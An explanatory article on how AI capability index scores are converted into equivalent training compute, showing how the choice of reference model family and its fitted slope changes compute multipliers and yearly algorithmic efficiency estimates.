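# Choosing the reference models when capability scores are converted into training compute

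## What it means to state a capability score as an amount of compute

A capability index is a single number for an AI model's general ability. Researchers estimate it from the model's scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and use it to rank models and track progress over time. On the index from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 1.60, and its GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 2.65. GPT-5 clearly ranks higher, but the index has no natural unit, so the 1.05-point gap could be a modest step or a vast one.

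Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a familiar unit in the field, and developers already budget for it. To convert a model's score into compute, an analyst chooses a reference set of models whose scores and training compute are known, works out how score rises with compute among them, and estimates how much compute they would need to reach that score. This amount is the model's equivalent compute. Dividing it by the compute actually used to train the model gives the compute multiplier. If GPT-5's multiplier were ten, the reference models would need ten times as much training compute as GPT-5 to match its score.

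The conversion also helps to show how much of a new model's improvement comes from using more compute and how much comes from using compute more efficiently. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that efficiency gains cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about six each year.

### Training compute, recipes and families

Compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Papers often omit the total, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how the organisation does this for its database of models. For the transformer, the network design behind most language models, a common shortcut is to multiply together the number of parameters (the adjustable weights), the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and six. By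 this method, training a model with 70 billion parameters on two trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Two models with the same training compute can differ a good deal in ability because their developers used different algorithms and data, which together make up the training recipe. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that share one recipe, such as Meta's Llama 2, which runs from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Because only the scale changes within a family, comparing its models shows roughly how compute alone affects ability.

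Capability increases with training compute in a fairly regular way. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) derived a measure of general capability from the benchmark results of 77 openly available models from 21 families. Within families whose models were trained with the same recipe, this measure rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and a linear fit explained more than 90% of the variation. The families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability.

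When a score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, whether it starts from 10²² FLOP or from 10²⁵. Differences in score therefore correspond to ratios of compute, and a small difference can correspond to a very large ratio. A small error in the slope of the line also produces a large error in the estimated compute.

### The Rosetta Stone index

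Ruan and colleagues had their own capability measure. Most of the estimates that bear on the choice of reference use the index of Ho and colleagues, a group from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, or its successor. They built it because single benchmarks wear out quickly. A hard mathematics test such as FrontierMath cannot tell GPT-2 from its weaker predecessor, as both would score zero, and an easy one cannot tell two strong recent models apart, as both would get nearly everything right. Each benchmark is informative only over a limited range of ability. Their solution was to stitch many of them together with one equation. For a model *m* and a benchmark *j*,

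$$\text{score}(m,j)=\sigma\big(\alpha_j\,(C_m-D_j)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. A model far below that point gets almost nothing right, and a model far above it is already so close to 100% that further gains in capability barely change its score.

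The benchmark slope sets how sharply scores climb in between. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, have the same difficulty in the worked example that Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives for the current version of the index, but ARC-AGI is much steeper. A model somewhat below that difficulty should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI; one somewhat above it should score 59% and 72%. (This slope belongs to a benchmark. The slope that matters for converting scores into compute is a different quantity, the number of index points that the reference gains when the natural logarithm of its compute rises by one.)

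Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Putting all the models on one scale therefore depends on overlap in the benchmarks they took. If enough models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, the fit can work out how far apart the two tests are in difficulty, and can then compare models that have no test in common. The group left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer because too few results connected them to the rest.

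The fit does not determine the scale's zero or the size of a point. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the benchmark slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 points apart, a gap that can produce a small or large difference in scores depending on the test. The equation predicts about 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5 on WinoGrande, but 37% and 63% on a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty halfway between the two models' capabilities.

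Capability gaps can also be stated in other units. Ho and colleagues suggest counting in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", which people who have used both models can understand, but which give little idea of what a system two jumps further on would be like. They also map the index to time horizons, a measure from Kwa and colleagues (2025) based on how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete at a set success rate. The two measures agree well (R² = 0.85), and the mapping puts GPT-5's time horizon at nearly 50 times GPT-4's, though Ho and colleagues call such readings fairly speculative. Compute has the advantage that the result doesn't depend on the arbitrary length of a point. If a different anchor made every point half as long, the gap between two models would double in points, but so would the number of points that the reference gains from each doubling of compute.

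Epoch AI maintains a continuously updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses the same equation but rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Based on those two models, one point on the original index equals about 24 points on the ECI.

| Model | Original index | ECI, September 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 126.2 |
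| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 137.6 |
| o1 (high effort on the original index) | 2.28 | 142.7 |
| o3 (high effort on the original index) | 2.51 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 (high effort on the original index) | 2.65 | 150.0 |

The ECI now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Ho and colleagues fitted it by least squares, but in autumn 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the switch moved scores by only about one ECI point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. They also report that the highest score in November 2026 was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

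Conversions into yearly growth rates start from how fast the frontier (the models with the highest scores at a given date) improves. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier score rose by 0.55 points a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The choice of benchmarks hardly affects this figure. When they refitted the index 100 times on random selections of benchmarks, the median was 0.54. The choice of period matters more, as their main analysis starts in 2023 and adding the sparse earlier data lowers the trend to 0.42.

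The pace may also have changed within the period. A fit that allows one change places it in April 2024, with a pace of 0.35 points a year before and 0.69 after. This fit alone is weak evidence, because the same method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. But later data also support an acceleration. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. It seems safest to treat 0.55 as an average over 2023 to 2025 rather than a constant.

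An index score averages over different abilities, and so does the equivalent compute calculated from it. Claude models, for example, do better than their index scores predict on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A figure for coding alone could be quite different.

### The same model against different references

Neither version of the index uses compute or release dates, so any relation researchers find between score and compute was not built into the index. The relation is clear in the original LLaMA family, whose models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters score 96, 100, 107 and 110 on the ECI. It is less clear in Llama 2, where the 34-billion-parameter model scores one point below the 13-billion-parameter model, though that difference is well within the uncertainty of either score.

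To convert GPT-5's score, though, someone has to decide whose relation between score and compute to use. The published estimates use references of three kinds:

- One fixed training recipe, so that equivalent compute is what a developer would have to spend to reach the score with that recipe and nothing newer.
- A pool of models from one period, made by many developers with many recipes, with a single line through all of them.
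- The current frontier, so that the standard of comparison moves up with each record-setting release.

The amount of compute that separates GPT-4's score from GPT-5's depends heavily on the choice of reference models. Ho and colleagues estimated how score rises with compute in three Llama families and took the average. If that relation held up to GPT-5's score, going from GPT-4's score to GPT-5's would take about 500 times as much compute. They also fitted one line through every model with a compute estimate, and on that line the same increase in score takes about 120 times as much. The pooled line is steeper because the larger models in the pool also tend to be newer and to have better recipes, so its slope includes some of the gain from those recipes.

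GPT-5's compute multiplier changes again when the reference is the frontier. Grok 4, which xAI released a month before GPT-5, was level with o3 near the top of the index when it came out. It took about five times GPT-5's training compute to reach a similar score, so GPT-5 has a multiplier of about five relative to Grok 4. If the frontier already includes GPT-5, however, the multiplier is one, as it will be for every later record-holder on the day it joins the frontier.

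Differences of this size matter because other researchers build on the results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which models how AI might speed up AI research, uses a figure from Epoch AI's work equivalent to 6.5 ECI points for each unit of log compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling. It assumes that better algorithms raise capability exactly as extra compute does. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which combines theory with training experiments, concludes that measured algorithmic progress depends strongly on the amount of compute and the point of reference.

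A claim that a model's score is equivalent to some multiple of its training compute is therefore incomplete without the reference models used for the conversion. The remaining questions are how much the multipliers and yearly growth rates change with the reference models, which reference models suit which purpose, and when the choice determines whether the conversion shows any progress at all.

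## How the reference enters the conversion

Ruan and colleagues define the *f*-equivalent FLOPs of any model *m* as the number of FLOPs that a model in the reference family *f* would need to match *m*. Their main reference is Llama 2, so they state capability in Llama 2 FLOPs.

### Why Llama 2 became the unit

The group wanted to use models' results on standard benchmarks to predict how the models would do on difficult tasks, such as unscrambling words or acting as agents. For each task, they combined the benchmark results into one number that tracked success on that task. The number was enough for prediction, but its scale was arbitrary, and they thought the analysis would be easier to interpret in FLOP.

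Equivalent compute serves as the common scale because it avoids two problems that rule out actual training compute: model families differ in efficiency, and proprietary models such as GPT-4 had no public compute figure. Once the reference line is set, benchmark results alone are enough to place a model on the scale.

They chose Llama 2 because it was then the most representative and widely used open family, and because its capability consistently rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. But their dataset has only three Llama 2 models, and the largest used only ten times the compute of the smallest. Of the 77 models they studied, 47 had no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2, so many of the equivalents were probably extrapolated below the range of the Llama 2 data. Elsewhere in the appendix, they tried to predict task performance from the compute of a single family. This typically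 took at least five models, and even then the two families they tested, Qwen1.5 and OPT, each gave accurate predictions on one task and poor ones on another.

The appendix has no test that replaces Llama 2 with another reference and compares the results. The robustness checks vary other things, such as the number of components extracted from the benchmark results and the cutoff between the weaker models used for fitting and the stronger ones used for testing. The omission does no harm for the group's own purpose, because switching to another family relabels the horizontal axis without changing any predicted task score.

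The paper also uses other references. For agent tasks, the unit is Llama-2-Chat, the version of Llama 2 tuned for conversation. The group also redrew its fitted curves for chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to write out its reasoning) on the scales of several model families, changing only the unit. The curves looked alike on most families' scales, but on the scale of the Phi family, which was trained largely on synthetic data, the benefit began much earlier and then grew more slowly.

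In this version, the group measured capability separately for each task, so the reference also had a separate slope for each task. Ten times more Llama 2 compute raised the log-odds of success by 2.00 in word unscrambling and by 5.50 in three-digit subtraction. A model could therefore have a different compute equivalent for each task, whereas a capability index with one score per model gives each model only one equivalent.

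### The formula

Suppose the reference's score *S* rises in a straight line with the natural logarithm of its training compute *F*:

$$S = k\ln F + b$$

The slope *k* is in points per unit of ln *F*. Multiplying it by 0.69 gives points per doubling of compute, and multiplying by 2.3 gives points per tenfold increase. The intercept *b* stands for the quality of the recipe. Ho and colleagues use the same equation.

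Now take a model *m* with score *S*ₘ and actual training compute *F*ₘ. To find the compute at which the reference would reach *S*ₘ, put that score into the equation and solve for *F*:

$$F_{\text{eq}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{S_m-b}{k}\right)$$

Dividing this equivalent compute by *F*ₘ gives the compute multiplier:

$$M = \frac{F_{\text{eq}}}{F_m} = \frac{1}{F_m}\exp\!\left(\frac{S_m-b}{k}\right)$$

On a chart with log compute on the x-axis and score on the y-axis, the horizontal distance from the model to the reference line gives the multiplier. A model on the line has a multiplier of one. A model to the left of the line reached its score with less compute than the reference would have needed, so its multiplier is above one.

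The score and the actual compute come from the model, and the reference contributes only *k* and *b*. The choice of reference therefore affects the conversion only through those two numbers, which have quite different effects.

### Equal slopes

Take two references, A and B, with the same slope *k* and different intercepts. For a model with score *S*, the ratio of the two equivalents is

$$\frac{F_{\text{eq}}^{A}}{F_{\text{eq}}^{B}}=\frac{\exp\big((S-b_A)/k\big)}{\exp\big((S-b_B)/k\big)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{b_B-b_A}{k}\right)$$

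The score cancels, so moving from B to A changes every model's equivalent compute, and therefore its multiplier, by the same factor. Growth rates stay the same because they compare a later multiplier with an earlier one, which cancels this factor. The order of the models by multiplier also stays the same.

If all families had the same slope, then, the choice among them would matter about as much as the choice between miles and kilometres. Some researchers do assume equal slopes. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, predict benchmark results for 30 model families by treating each skill, such as reasoning, as a function of model size and training data. The slopes for a given skill are common to all families, and each family has its own intercept, which the group interprets as its efficiency in turning compute into skill. (Their equation has separate terms for parameters and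 tokens, so it is somewhat richer than a line in total compute.)

The reason for assuming that families share a slope is largely practical. Most families contain only a few models, so estimating a separate slope for each family is hard or impossible. With shared slopes, one model is enough to place a family. The predictions compared well with those of rival methods, which suggests that the assumption works well enough for forecasting benchmark scores. This is weaker evidence that the slopes are equal, because a small difference in slope can have little effect on a predicted score but a large effect on equivalent compute.

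### Unequal slopes

If the slopes differ, the score no longer cancels:

$$\ln\frac{F_{\text{eq}}^{A}}{F_{\text{eq}}^{B}}=S\left(\frac{1}{k_A}-\frac{1}{k_B}\right)-\left(\frac{b_A}{k_A}-\frac{b_B}{k_B}\right)$$

The logarithm of the ratio is a straight line in *S*, so the ratio grows or shrinks exponentially as scores rise. The two references give the same multiplier at exactly one score, where their lines cross. Above that score, the reference with the smaller slope gives the larger multiplier, because each extra point corresponds to a larger increase in compute. Below it, the order is reversed.

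The choice of reference also changes the growth rate. If scores rise by *s* points in a year, equivalent compute grows by a factor of exp(*s*/*k*_A) on one reference and exp(*s*/*k*_B) on the other, and adjusting the intercepts cannot remove this difference.

Even the ranking of models by efficiency can change. Model 1 has a higher multiplier than model 2 when

$$\frac{S_1-S_2}{k}>\ln\frac{F_1}{F_2}$$

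The intercept is absent from this condition, but the slope is there. Suppose model 1 scores higher and used more compute. On a reference with a small slope, its extra points are worth a great deal of compute, and it comes out as the more efficient of the two. On a reference with a large enough slope, the extra points are worth less than the extra compute, and model 2 comes out ahead. (The ranking by equivalent compute is safe, as it always matches the ranking by score.)

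The model from Ruan and colleagues allows for this case, since each family has its own slope and its own intercept.

### From score growth to efficiency growth

The same formula turns a trend in scores into a yearly efficiency gain. Let the frontier score rise by *s* points a year, so that after *t* years it is *S*₀ + *st*. The frontier's equivalent compute is then

$$F_{\text{eq}}(t)=\exp\!\left(\frac{S_0+st-b}{k}\right)=F_{\text{eq}}(0)\,\big(e^{s/k}\big)^{t}$$

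It grows by a factor of exp(*s*/*k*) each year. The intercept affects the starting level and has no effect on the growth.

Part of this growth is simply more compute. If the physical compute in frontier models grows by a factor *g* each year, their multiplier grows by what remains after division:

$$\text{yearly efficiency gain}=\frac{e^{s/k}}{g}$$

Ho and colleagues calculate their yearly gain by a different but equivalent method. They calculate an intercept for each frontier model, *b*ₘ = *S*ₘ − *k* ln *F*ₘ, find how much it rises in a year (Δ*b*), and report exp(Δ*b*/*k*). Over a year the score rises by *s* and ln *F* rises by ln *g*, so Δ*b* = *s* − *k* ln *g*, and exp(Δ*b*/*k*) = exp(*s*/*k*)/*g*.

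Their published figures allow a check. With their average slope of 0.168 and a frontier that rises by 0.55 points a year, equivalent compute grows about 26-fold annually. Their central estimate of the efficiency gain is about sixfold. Dividing the growth in equivalent compute by this gain implies that physical compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, close to the 4.1-fold growth that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* takes as the trend for notable models. An exact match isn't expected, because the efficiency figure leaves out distilled models (those trained on the outputs of a larger model), while the 0.55 includes them.

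Economists use the same method to estimate productivity growth, which they take to be the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain (the Solow residual). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress this way too. A residual also includes any errors made in calculating it. The growth of physical compute does not depend on the reference, so if the slope is too low, all of the resulting excess in equivalent compute counts as efficiency.

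When the reference slope *k* equals *s*/ln *g*, the growth in compute accounts for all of the growth in scores, and the yearly efficiency gain is exactly one, which means no improvement. If the slope is steeper, efficiency seems to fall.

### An example with round numbers

Suppose a frontier model scores 110 and was trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP. A year later, a new frontier model scores 120 and was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. The frontier has risen by 10 points and physical compute has grown fivefold.

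The base reference scores 100 at 10²³ FLOP and gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. It would need 10²⁴ FLOP to reach 110, five times what the first model used, and 10²⁵ FLOP to reach 120, ten times what the second model used. The multiplier therefore doubles in a year, from 5 to 10. The growth formula gives the same result, since 10 points correspond to a tenfold increase in equivalent compute, and dividing that by the fivefold growth in physical compute gives two.

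Here are the same two models against three other invented references.

| Reference | Score at 10²³ FLOP | Points per tenfold compute | Multiplier, first model | Multiplier, second model | Yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Better recipe, same slope | 110 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Shallow | 100 | 5 | 50 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Steep | 100 | 20 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

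Moving to the better recipe divides both multipliers by ten, so the yearly gain stays at two. With the shallow reference, the first multiplier is ten times its base figure and the second is a hundred times its own, so the yearly gain rises to 20. With the steep reference, the second model comes out less efficient than the first, although neither model has changed. The two come out equally efficient when the reference slope is about 14 points per tenfold increase in compute.

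### Why a small slope is dangerous

Analysts have to estimate *k*, usually from a handful of models, and the formula divides by it and then takes an exponential. Suppose that with the correct slope a certain gap in score is worth a compute ratio of *R*. If the estimate of the slope is off by a proportion ε, the calculated ratio becomes

$$R^{\,1/(1+\varepsilon)}$$

A slope 20% too low turns a true ratio of 100 into 316, which is 216 too high, while a slope 20% too high turns it into 46, which is only 54 too low. The distortion also grows with the true ratio. When the true ratio is 10, the same two slope errors give about 18 and 7.

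When the slope is small, a given gap in score converts to a larger compute ratio, and an error of a given number of points is a larger share of the slope. In the example, an error of one point per tenfold changes the yearly gain from 2 to between 1.6 and 2.6 on the base reference, and from 20 to between 9 and 63 on the shallow reference. Because these ranges extend further upward than downward, the calculated ratios will on average be too large if errors in *k* are as likely to be high as low.

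How much a slope error matters for a single model depends on where the model lies. A least-squares line always passes through the average of its data, so the conversion can also be written as

$$F_{\text{eq}}=\bar F\,\exp\!\left(\frac{S_m-\bar S}{k}\right)$$

where the barred quantities are the reference family's average score and the (geometric) average of its compute. For a model that scores near the family's average, the exponent is close to zero and a wrong slope does little harm. The error grows as the model's score moves away from that average, and frontier models tend to be far above the older open families that serve as references.

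*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a central estimate that algorithms became 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The figure depends heavily on how much faster the Transformer improves with compute than the LSTM, an older network design. The researchers changed the gap between the two scaling exponents by 25% in either direction. When they kept the scaling lines' values fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a level their experiments covered, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they instead kept the lines' coefficients fixed, which amounts to pivoting the lines at a single FLOP, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. Pivoting inside the data is more sensible, but the estimate still spans a factor of 74.

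A well-placed pivot does not reduce the effect of slope errors on yearly growth rates. The factor exp(*s*/*k*) does not contain the average score, so an error in the slope has its full effect wherever the frontier is. Ho and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty in their yearly gain to the slope.

With very few reference models, the confidence interval for a high-scoring model's equivalent compute can have no upper limit. This happens when the confidence interval for the fitted slope includes zero, because the conversion divides by that slope. Ruan and colleagues had only three Llama 2 models. A line fitted to three models leaves one degree of freedom, so the usual 95% interval for the slope extends 12.7 standard errors to each side. The standard error would have to be under 8% of the slope for the equivalent compute to have an upper limit.

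### A gain function and a gain multiplier

Researchers compare individual models with the reference, but they also compare whole training methods. A single number can leave out important information when they compare methods.

Forethought's August 2026 essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains the usual measure, compute-equivalent gain. A new algorithm's gain over an old one is the compute the old one needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the compute the new one needs to reach the same level. The gain may be the same at every scale, or it may differ, for example 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

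In an appendix, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* distinguishes a gain function from a gain multiplier. The gain function from algorithm A to algorithm A′ gives a number *G*(*F*) for each amount of compute *F*, such that training with A at *F* performs as well as training with A′ at *F*/*G*(*F*). "Algorithm" here covers everything except compute, including the network design and the balance between model size and data. The gain multiplier is the function's value at one chosen amount of compute.

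This fits the conversion directly. Let A be the reference and A′ the recipe behind some new model. Then *F* is the new model's equivalent compute, *F*/*G*(*F*) is the compute it actually used, and *G*(*F*) is its compute multiplier. If both recipes follow straight lines, with slope *k* and intercept *b* for the reference and *k*′ and *b*′ for the new recipe, setting their scores equal gives

$$\ln G(F)=\left(1-\frac{k}{k'}\right)\ln F+\frac{b'-b}{k'}$$

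If the slopes are equal, the term in ln *F* vanishes and the gain is constant; otherwise the gain changes whenever compute does.

The base and steep families from the example show how much this can matter when the base family is the reference and the steep family is a new recipe. Both score 100 at 10²³ FLOP, so the gain is 1. At 10²⁵ FLOP the base family scores 120, which the steep family reaches with 10²⁴ FLOP, so the gain is 10. At 10²⁷ FLOP the gain is 100. At 10²¹ FLOP it is 0.1, and a researcher testing at that scale would reject the new recipe because it needs ten times as much compute as the reference.

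If a developer adopts the steep recipe and raises its compute from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, its multiplier rises from 10 to 100. In a time series of multipliers, this would look like a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though no new algorithm was invented and the gain function between the two recipes stayed the same.

A multiplier is also ambiguous unless its source states the compute at which it applies and which training method that compute refers to. The gain of 10 applies at 10²⁵ FLOP of base training or, equivalently, at 10²⁴ FLOP of steep training. Someone who looks up the function at 10²⁴ FLOP because that is the new model's budget gets 3.2 instead.

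The appendix covers two special cases. If the gain is known to be constant, it can be measured at any level of performance that both algorithms reach. The researchers relied on this when they removed components from a small Transformer one at a time and compared all the versions at the lowest loss (prediction error) they could all reach. If an algorithm stops improving at some level, the function may have no value beyond that level, because no amount of compute would get the algorithm past it.

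Ho and colleagues estimate a single yearly efficiency gain that is meant to hold at every scale. This assumes constant gain functions, where better recipes raise *b* but don't change *k*. They acknowledge that progress could also change *k*, in which case the gain might be larger at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. They had too few frontier models at widely different amounts of compute to test this.

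## One training recipe as the reference

Converting a score into compute requires a slope that reflects what extra compute does when nothing else changes. A line fitted to all developers' models combines the effect of compute with the effect of better recipes, because recipes improved while compute grew. Ho and colleagues call this a common problem in attempts to measure algorithmic progress, and they avoid it by taking the slope from model families.

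### The case for holding the recipe fixed

The aim is to find out how much compute an old recipe would have needed to match a new model. Measuring this directly would require training a model with the old recipe at enormous scale, which developers have little reason to do once they have a better one. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) describes the common workaround, in which researchers train models of several sizes with the same algorithms and data, see how performance rises with compute, and extrapolate.

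A company can use one of its own training recipes as the reference. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, and the scaling curve for its 2025 algorithms shows that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to do as well. The new algorithms are therefore about three times as efficient. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from comparisons of this kind. A company is well placed to make them because it knows how much compute each run used and can train extra small models to draw the curve. Outside researchers have to work with the model families that developers release.

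A fixed recipe also avoids assuming that every developer has equally good algorithms and data at any given time, as some statistical models do by letting efficiency depend only on the date. Anson Ho, the first author of the Rosetta Stone paper, acknowledges in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that one of his earlier papers made this assumption. Parker Whitfill argued that the resulting bias could be large, with efficiency perhaps growing as much as nine times slower than that paper estimated. The problem doesn't arise within one model family, because a single developer made all the models.

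Since the recipe includes the training data, a gain measured against a fixed recipe covers better data as well as better algorithms. Ho now suspects that data accounts for most of the gain. This doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it makes the usual name for the result, "algorithmic progress", too narrow.

### From three families to one yearly gain

For each model family, Ho and colleagues plot the models' scores against the logarithm of their training compute, fit a straight line and take its slope *k*. They then average the slopes, weighting each family by its number of models. Every family has four models, so this is an ordinary average.

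The second step is to use this average to calculate the intercepts of frontier models and convert the yearly rise in those intercepts into an efficiency gain.

Three model families had enough data, all of them from Meta. The table shows the results of using each family's slope alone, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Reference family | Slope *k* | Yearly rise in frontier intercept | Yearly efficiency gain |
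|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 [0.12, 0.48] | 5× [2, 10] |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 [0.05, 0.47] | 4× [1, 10] |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 [0.24, 0.49] | 20× [7, 50] |

With the average slope of 0.168, the intercepts of frontier models rise by 0.297 points a year, and exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the paper's central estimate. A developer who never increased training compute would therefore still gain about 0.3 points a year from better recipes, more than half of the frontier's yearly rise of 0.55.

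The rounded entries for LLaMA 3.1 give a gain of 28, not 20. Rounding is enough to explain the difference, because the slope is so small that its third decimal place affects the gain noticeably. For example, a slope of 0.1245 and a rise of 0.395 would appear in the table as 0.12 and 0.40, but they give a gain of about 24, which is 20 to one significant figure.

### GPT-4 to GPT-5 on each family's slope

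The largest of the three slopes is only 1.7 times the smallest, but the compute ratios they imply differ by much more because the conversion is exponential. For the 1.05-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the compute ratio is exp(1.05/*k*). The ratios below are calculations from the published slopes, not results that Ho and colleagues report.

On LLaMA's slope, going from GPT-4's score to GPT-5's takes about 340 times as much compute. On LLaMA 2's slope it takes about 190 times as much, and on LLaMA 3.1's about 6,300 times. Switching between two generations of Meta's models can therefore change the answer by a factor of 33, even though GPT-4 and GPT-5 have kept exactly the same scores. (All three ratios assume that the lines stay straight well beyond the scores the families reached.)

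The largest ratio is also the least certain. A slope printed as 0.12 could be anything from 0.115 to 0.125, and the ratio falls from about 9,200 to 4,400 across that range. For LLaMA 2, the same amount of rounding moves the ratio only between about 170 and 220.

### Recovering the published gains

The published yearly gains differ for the same reason. Each is nearly equal to exp(0.55/*k*) divided by 4.5, the yearly growth factor in physical compute that the paper's central figures imply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar growth rate, about fivefold a year, for the most compute-intensive models.

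The next table shows this calculation for each slope. The third, fourth and fifth columns are calculated from the paper's figures, and only the last column contains published gains.

| Reference | Slope *k* | Compute ratio, GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Yearly growth in equivalent compute | Divided by 4.5 | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 340 | 21 | 4.7 | 5 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 190 | 16 | 3.5 | 4 |
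| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 6,300 | 98 | 22 | 20 |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 520 | 26 | 5.9 | 6 |

The figure of 4.5 comes from the last row, so that row has to match, and only the other three are a fair check on the arithmetic. With fivefold growth in physical compute, the family gains would be 4.2, 3.1 and 20, which are still close to the published numbers.

Every row of the calculation uses the same frontier trend and compute growth, so nearly all of the difference between a gain of 4 and a gain of 20 comes from the slope. Better data on frontier models would do little to narrow that difference.

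Using more recent frontier data changes the result less than the choice of family does. Epoch AI puts the pace since September 2024 at 14 ECI points a year, or roughly 0.59 points on the original index. If physical compute had kept growing 4.5-fold a year, the average slope would give a yearly gain of about 7 instead of 6. But Ho observes that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Dividing by a smaller growth in compute gives a larger gain, so 7 may be too low for this period.

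### Letting in distilled models

The main analysis leaves out distilled models because their training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model they were distilled from. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took only 3% as much compute to train.

Distillation can distort the reference as well as the frontier trend. If a developer distils the small models in a family from the largest one, the small models will score too high for their recorded compute. This flattens the family's line, and the smaller slope inflates the yearly gain for every later model.

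Excluding distilled models is hard to do properly, since developers often don't disclose how they trained a model. Ho and colleagues think even o3 may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Synthetic data (training text that other models wrote) raises the same problem, because outsiders rarely know how much a developer used. The group therefore repeated the analysis without the exclusion, which let them add a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

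| Reference family | Slope *k* | Yearly gain, distilled models excluded | Yearly gain, distilled models included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | not used | 8× [4, 20] |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× [2, 10] | 5× [3, 10] |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× [1, 10] | 3× [2, 7] |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× [7, 50] | 20× [8, 40] |

The average slope falls to 0.1625 and the central gain falls to about 5. By the calculation above, the smaller slope alone would have raised the gain to about 6.6, so the fall must come from the wider set of frontier models. The gain is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for the yearly rise in the intercept runs from 0.0 to 0.5 points, and a rise of zero would mean no efficiency gain.

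The agreement between 5 and 6 is good evidence that the treatment of distilled models matters little, but weak evidence that the slope is right, because three of the four families are the same in both analyses. However, Qwen 2.5 adds a developer other than Meta, and its slope falls between those of LLaMA 3.1 and the two older families.

### How well the slopes are known

The method assumes that a model family's score rises linearly with log compute when the recipe is fixed, and that one slope is adequate for all recipes.

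The first has good support. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) covers 6,612 checkpoints (copies of models, including ones saved partway through training) on ten benchmarks. Its measure of ability is much like the capability index but is estimated from individual questions. Ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

A slope estimated from only four models can be imprecise. Four points leave two degrees of freedom, so the usual 95% interval for the slope extends 4.3 standard errors to each side. If the standard error of LLaMA's slope were only 10% of the slope, the interval would run from about 0.10 to 0.26, and the corresponding yearly gain would run from almost 50 down to about 2.

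The published intervals do not include this uncertainty. Ho and colleagues derive them from the scatter of the frontier intercepts around their trend over time, and treat the slope as exact. For LLaMA, dividing the limits of the intercept's rise, 0.12 and 0.48, by the slope of 0.18 and exponentiating gives gains of 1.9 and 14, which round to the published 2 and 10 at one significant figure. The paper's overall range of 1 to 50 reflects the disagreement between families, but allowing for the error in each family's slope as well would widen it.

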